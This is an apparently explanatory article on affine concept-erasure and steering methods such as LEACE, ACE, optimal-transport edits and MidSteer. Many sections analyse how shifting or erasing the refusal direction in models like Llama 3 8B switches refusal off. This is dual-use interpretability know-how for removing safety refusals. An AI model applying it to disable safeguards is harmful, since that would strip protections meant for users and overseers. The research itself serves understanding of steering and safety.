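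### Every constant erases equally well

An affine edit has the form

v′ = Pv + b

where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. It moves the harmful mean to Pμ+ + b and the harmless mean to Pμ− + b. The difference between these is P(μ+ − μ−) = Pr, so the edit erases the distinction exactly when

Pr = 0

The constant b cancels, so the requirement to erase a concept cannot determine the offset.

Projection to zero and ACE use the same matrix, which removes the component along r. They differ only in the offset b, which is 0 for projection, proj(μ−) for ACE with α = 0, and proj(μ+) for ACE with α = 1. All three therefore erase the linear difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the edited layer. But the two ACE settings had opposite effects on refusal in Llama 3 8B.

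Erasing a concept makes the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable to a linear classifier, but it doesn't determine which kind they will both resemble, so it is different from setting the concept to "absent". Similarly, Marshall and colleagues note that projection to zero removes the linear information but doesn't guarantee that the edited activation lies in a meaningful region of activation space.

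### Least distortion preserves the overall mean

To choose among the possible erasers, Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes activations least, measured by the average squared distance between v and v′. If μ is the mean over all prompts, this distance splits into two parts:

average of ‖v′ − v‖² = average of ‖(P − I)(v − μ)‖² + ‖Pμ + b − μ‖²

Here I is the identity matrix. Only the last term, the squared distance by which the edit moves the overall mean, contains b. It is zero when b = μ − Pμ, so the best constant keeps the overall mean in place. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses this constant and the best matrix P.

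Since the edit makes the class means equal and leaves the overall mean unchanged, both class means must end up at the overall mean. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the harmless mean is 6 and the harmful mean is 10. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, LEACE moves both means to 8:

| Edit | Level after the edit | Harmless mean moves by | Harmful mean moves by | Average squared distance |
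|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection to zero | 0 | 6 | 10 | 68 |
| ACE, α = 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| LEACE | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ACE, α = 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

LEACE distorts the means least, but it leaves them halfway between the typical levels for answered and refused prompts. Their position depends on the mix of prompts in the sample. If 90% of the prompts were harmful, LEACE would move both means to 9.6, close to the ordinary harmful level.

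In a 2023 post on the EleutherAI blog, Belrose also derived the best eraser for when each prompt's label is known. With balanced classes, it adds r/2 to every harmless activation and subtracts r/2 from every harmful one, so the means again meet halfway. Belrose warns that this edit can leave nonlinear traces of the label. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

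The best constant depends on which prompts the average distance covers. Someone who wants to remove refusal may care mainly about limiting distortion on harmless prompts. If the average covers only those prompts, μ− replaces μ in the derivation and the best constant becomes μ− − Pμ−. For the matrix that ACE uses, this is proj(μ−), which gives ACE with α = 0. ACE's reference point therefore also minimizes distortion if only harmless prompts count. For the same matrix, a constant of zero is best only if the mean to be preserved has no component along r.

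These results hold for any label, including gender or part of speech. A constant is needed because the activations have a nonzero mean, so the need for one isn't evidence about how a model computes refusal. Squared distance is also only a proxy for the damage an edit does. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE is optimal for every fixed weighting of directions, but normalization makes the effect of an edit depend on the activation itself, which a fixed weighting can't account for.

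### Orthogonal and oblique projection

The condition Pr = 0 specifies which direction an edit maps to zero, but not where the activations land. If the activations form a slanted cloud of points in a plane and r points straight up, erasing the concept means moving every point vertically onto a chosen line. An orthogonal projection uses a horizontal line, while an oblique projection can use a line that follows the cloud's slant, so the points move less on average.

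*LEACE* includes an example with four points. Applied to refusal, suppose the harmful activations are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the harmless ones are (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so r = (0, 2). The two projections give:

| Original activation | Orthogonal projection | Oblique projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), harmful | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0), harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
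| (−1, 0), harmful | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2), harmless | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits erase the concept completely, because each edited position contains one harmful and one harmless prompt. The average squared distance is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for the oblique one. The oblique distance is smaller because the first entry helps predict the second, so part of the second entry has nothing to do with harmfulness and can stay.

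For two classes, the LEACE formula simplifies to

v′ = v − [(r·Σ⁻¹(v − μ)) / (r·Σ⁻¹r)] r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, assumed to be invertible. LEACE therefore moves each activation only along r, but the distance depends on the whole activation. If the activations are equally spread in all directions, Σ cancels and the formula becomes

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(μ)

This is ACE with the overall mean as its reference point (α = 0.5 if the classes are balanced). Every activation then has the same component along r. If the spread is unequal, the components can differ, as they do for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the example.

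Belrose and colleagues tested how much the form of the projection matters by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that projects orthogonally and adds no constant. SAL thus resembles projection to zero, but with several directions instead of one. They measured the remaining prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

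| Model | No edit | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column gives the error of a predictor that knows how common each token is but ignores the context. SAL made all seven models worse than this predictor. LEACE did less damage in every model but still made three of them worse than the predictor. Removing random directions had little effect. These results are evidence against projecting to zero at every layer. They don't show how much of SAL's damage came from the missing constant, because LEACE differs from SAL in both its constant and its slant.

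An edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so averages from the unedited model may no longer apply at later layers. In the experiment, Belrose and colleagues therefore computed each layer's edit after applying the edits to all earlier layers. Extending ACE to every layer would raise the same problem, because the harmless mean at a later layer could change.

### Why LEACE may have failed on refusal

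LEACE did not make ACE's control of refusal more uniform across prompts. Marshall and colleagues report that such methods were "actively detrimental in many cases" in preliminary experiments, but give no figures or explanation.

One possible reason, which Marshall and colleagues did not test, is that setting α to 0 put the average prompt midway between the harmless and harmful means. This would happen if they kept LEACE's own constant and then added αr. Small differences between prompts could then determine whether the model refused, even though this setting was meant to switch refusal off.

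This can't be the whole explanation if LEACE also widened the gap between the refusal curves for harmful and harmless prompts. Changing the constant moves both curves sideways by the same amount, which changes the setting at which a gap appears but not the size of the gap. The explanation also wouldn't apply if the researchers combined LEACE's matrix with the harmless mean.

The slant of the projection is another possible cause. ACE gives every prompt the same component along r, whereas LEACE is designed to preserve variation along r that other parts of the activation can predict. This reduces distortion but works against standardized steering. Oblique projections can also make activations longer. In early tests of erasure at every layer, Belrose and colleagues found that activation lengths at some layers grew without limit until the outputs became invalid. They solved this by mixing in some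 of the orthogonal projection.

### Why edits use the difference in means

All of these methods move activations along r, even though the harmful and harmless labels may not match the concept the model uses. Belrose gave a theoretical reason for this choice in another 2023 post on the EleutherAI blog.

Suppose the model reads its own concept, such as refusal or danger, with a linear score

η(v) = β·v + k

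where the researcher doesn't know β or k. The argument assumes only that this score would predict the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. It follows that β·r > 0. Otherwise, the average score on harmful prompts would be no higher than on harmless ones, and a constant would do at least as well. Conversely, any β with β·r > 0 satisfies the assumption after suitable rescaling and a suitable choice of k.

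Adding a positive multiple t of r therefore always raises the score:

η(v + tr) − η(v) = t(β·r) > 0

The difference in means is "worst-case optimal" in the sense that no other direction has this guarantee. In the earlier two-dimensional example, r = (2, 1). The direction (1, 0) looks similar, but the model might use β = (−1, 3). Then β·r = 1, which is positive as required, but β·(1, 0) = −1, so moving along (1, 0) would lower the score.

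The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, because β·r could be tiny. If β were known, moving along it would be more efficient than moving along r. The theorem is therefore compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that vectors far from the difference in means can also steer refusal. Since k cancels from the difference between the two scores, the theorem supports r as a direction for addition whatever the offset, and it does not restrict the zero point.

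### Turning one class into another

Erasure treats the two classes symmetrically, but removing refusal is a one-way change. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) made this distinction for toxic text in *Representation Surgery*, pointing out that a model that can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. They therefore looked for the smallest affine edit that gives one class the mean of the target class and leaves the target class unchanged.

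If harmful prompts are the class to change and harmless ones are the target, the solution is

- for a harmful prompt: v′ = v + μ− − μ+ = v − r
- for a harmless prompt: v′ = v

This is activation addition with a coefficient of −1, applied only to harmful prompts. To see why, let d = v′ − v be the movement of each harmful activation. The requirement that the means match fixes the average of d at −r. The average squared distance is

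average of ‖d‖² = ‖r‖² + variance of d

where the variance is the total over all entries of d. This is smallest when every activation moves by the same amount. As with ordinary activation addition, the result doesn't depend on α0.

The translation changes activations less than ACE with α = 0 does, but it preserves the differences among harmful prompts. Setting the component is therefore better if every prompt must have the same level.

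Applying the translation to every prompt would leave the gap between the means unchanged. In the LEACE theorem, this corresponds to P = I, so Pr = r and the edit erases nothing. Restricting the translation to harmful prompts makes the means equal but requires a way to recognize those prompts, such as the similarity check in SteeringSafety's conditional steering.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

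Two classes with equal means can still differ in their spread. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second edit, which also gives the source class the target's covariance. With harmful prompts as the source, the edit for them is

v′ = μ− + W(v − μ+)

where W = Σ+^(−1/2) (Σ+^(1/2) Σ− Σ+^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ+^(−1/2)

Here Σ+ and Σ− are the covariance matrices of the harmful and harmless activations. In one dimension, W is the harmless standard deviation divided by the harmful one. Suppose the harmful prompts have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, while the harmless prompts have mean 6 and standard deviation 1. A harmful prompt at 12 is one standard deviation above its mean, so the edit moves it to 7, one standard deviation above the harmless mean. Plain translation would move it to 8.

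The same formula appears in optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. If both classes have Gaussian distributions, this edit turns one into the other with the smallest average squared movement.

Singh and colleagues tested both edits on short biographies. They trained classifiers to predict each person's profession and measured how much the rate of correct identification differed between men and women. With activations from Llama 2 7B, this gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.133 with LEACE, 0.139 with matched means, and 0.085 with matched means and covariances. The last method lowered accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.3%. Matching covariances also gave the smallest gap for BERT and GPT-2. But in a separate experiment on dialect and sentiment, it reduced bias by about as much as matching means alone.

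To test the edits on generated text, they steered the last layer of GPT-2 Large away from toxicity. In one version they edited only the activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean, and in another they edited every activation. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, then averaged the score of the most toxic continuation across prompts. They also measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of ordinary articles. Higher perplexity means worse prediction.

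| Edit | Activations edited | Average maximum toxicity | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.39 | 22.6 |
| Match means | Closer to toxic mean | 0.33 | 22.7 |
| Match means and covariances | Closer to toxic mean | 0.29 | 24.2 |
| Match means | All | 0.28 | 23.7 |
| Match means and covariances | All | 0.17 | 54.0 |

Editing every activation reduced toxicity more than editing selectively, but it damaged ordinary text, especially with the covariance edit. This fits the theory, which treats the edit as a correction for one class only. Several existing methods reduced toxicity more than the selective edits did. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they computed the averages at the last token of complete sentences but applied the edits at every generation step, a mismatch similar to the one in ACE.

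Singh and colleagues did not test refusal, but their results suggest another reason why a model might still respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts after the component along r is equalized. The two groups could still differ in spread. In March 2026, researchers applied optimal transport to refusal, matching covariance as well as mean.

### When projection to zero is the best eraser

Projection to zero also has a theoretical justification, although it requires strong assumptions. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that it is the least-distorting affine eraser when activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. That covariance means that every entry has a variance of 1 and no two entries are correlated. With μ = 0 and Σ = I, the LEACE formula reduces to

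v′ = v − proj(v)

The covariance assumption makes the best projection orthogonal, and the zero mean removes the constant term. For a single direction r, weaker conditions are enough. By the LEACE formula, projection to zero is optimal whenever μ is perpendicular to r and r is an eigenvector of the activations' covariance matrix.

Real activations do not generally meet these conditions. Projection to zero still erases the linear information, but it can move activations much farther than necessary.

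Even where the conditions hold, projection to zero would not switch refusal off. If a share p of the prompts is harmful, the overall mean has coefficient α0 + p along r. This is zero only when α0 = −p, or −1/2 with balanced classes. Llama-3.2-3B came close to this halfway case. Projection to zero reaches the harmless level only when α0 = 0.

Gaintseva and colleagues then moved from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. The simplest replacement reflects an activation by subtracting twice its projection, which is optimal for swapping two classes under the same assumptions. Without those assumptions, the reflection needs a constant that keeps the overall mean fixed. In the balanced one-dimensional example, the reflection is around 8, so harmful prompts move from 10 to 6 and harmless ones from 6 to 10. That would make the model more likely to refuse ordinary requests.

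Their main method, MidSteer, aims for a one-way change. If Z₁ marks examples of the source concept and Z₂ marks examples of the target, it finds the least-distorting affine edit that satisfies

Cov(v′, Z₁) = Cov(v, Z₂)

After the edit, activations have the same relation to the source label that they originally had to the target label. If the two groups are equally common, the source mean moves to the original target mean. The constant is again μ − Pμ, which keeps the overall mean fixed.

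If the condition is applied directly to refusal, with a dataset of only harmful and harmless prompts, then Z₂ = 1 − Z₁ and the condition becomes the one for a full swap. A one-way change would require a broader dataset that also contains other prompts. The fixed point would then be the mean of that dataset, not the harmless mean.

### MidSteer's language-model tests

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the methods on chat models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, editing the output of every self-attention layer. They used 1,000 examples to estimate how activations relate to a concept and 50,000 to estimate the overall covariance. Some tests replaced one object with another, such as a horse with a motorcycle or a dog with a cat. Across a range of strengths, MidSteer gave a better balance between replacing the source concept and preserving other content.

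The experiment most closely related to safety was an attempt to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. "Uncentered steering" below subtracts a multiple of the projection, v − β proj(v), so β = 1 sets the projection to zero and β = 2 reflects v. "Centered swap" makes the corresponding edit around the overall mean and adjusts for covariance. A classifier scored toxicity, a reward model scored helpfulness, and a model judge scored how well the edited model handled four unrelated concepts, including politeness and mathematics.

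| Method | β | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Uncentered steering | 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 |
| Uncentered steering | 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| Centered swap | 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 8.47 |
| Centered swap | 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

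In the rows for β = 5, where the edit is strong, uncentered steering caused a collapse on unrelated concepts, but the centered swap did not. Uncentered steering uses the origin as its center, so it moves the average activation by five times its component along the steering direction, whereas the centered swap leaves the average in place. The adjustment for covariance could also have contributed to the different results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of centering.

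MidSteer reduced toxicity most, but it did not raise helpfulness, the target concept, above its original level. The proofs establish least distortion only at β = 2 for the centered swap and β = 1 for MidSteer, so they do not cover the reported steering strengths.

These tests do not measure refusal. Gaintseva and colleagues chose prompts that were already toxic because chat models often refuse direct requests for toxic text. A model that refused more often could therefore have received a lower toxicity score even if its other responses had not changed.
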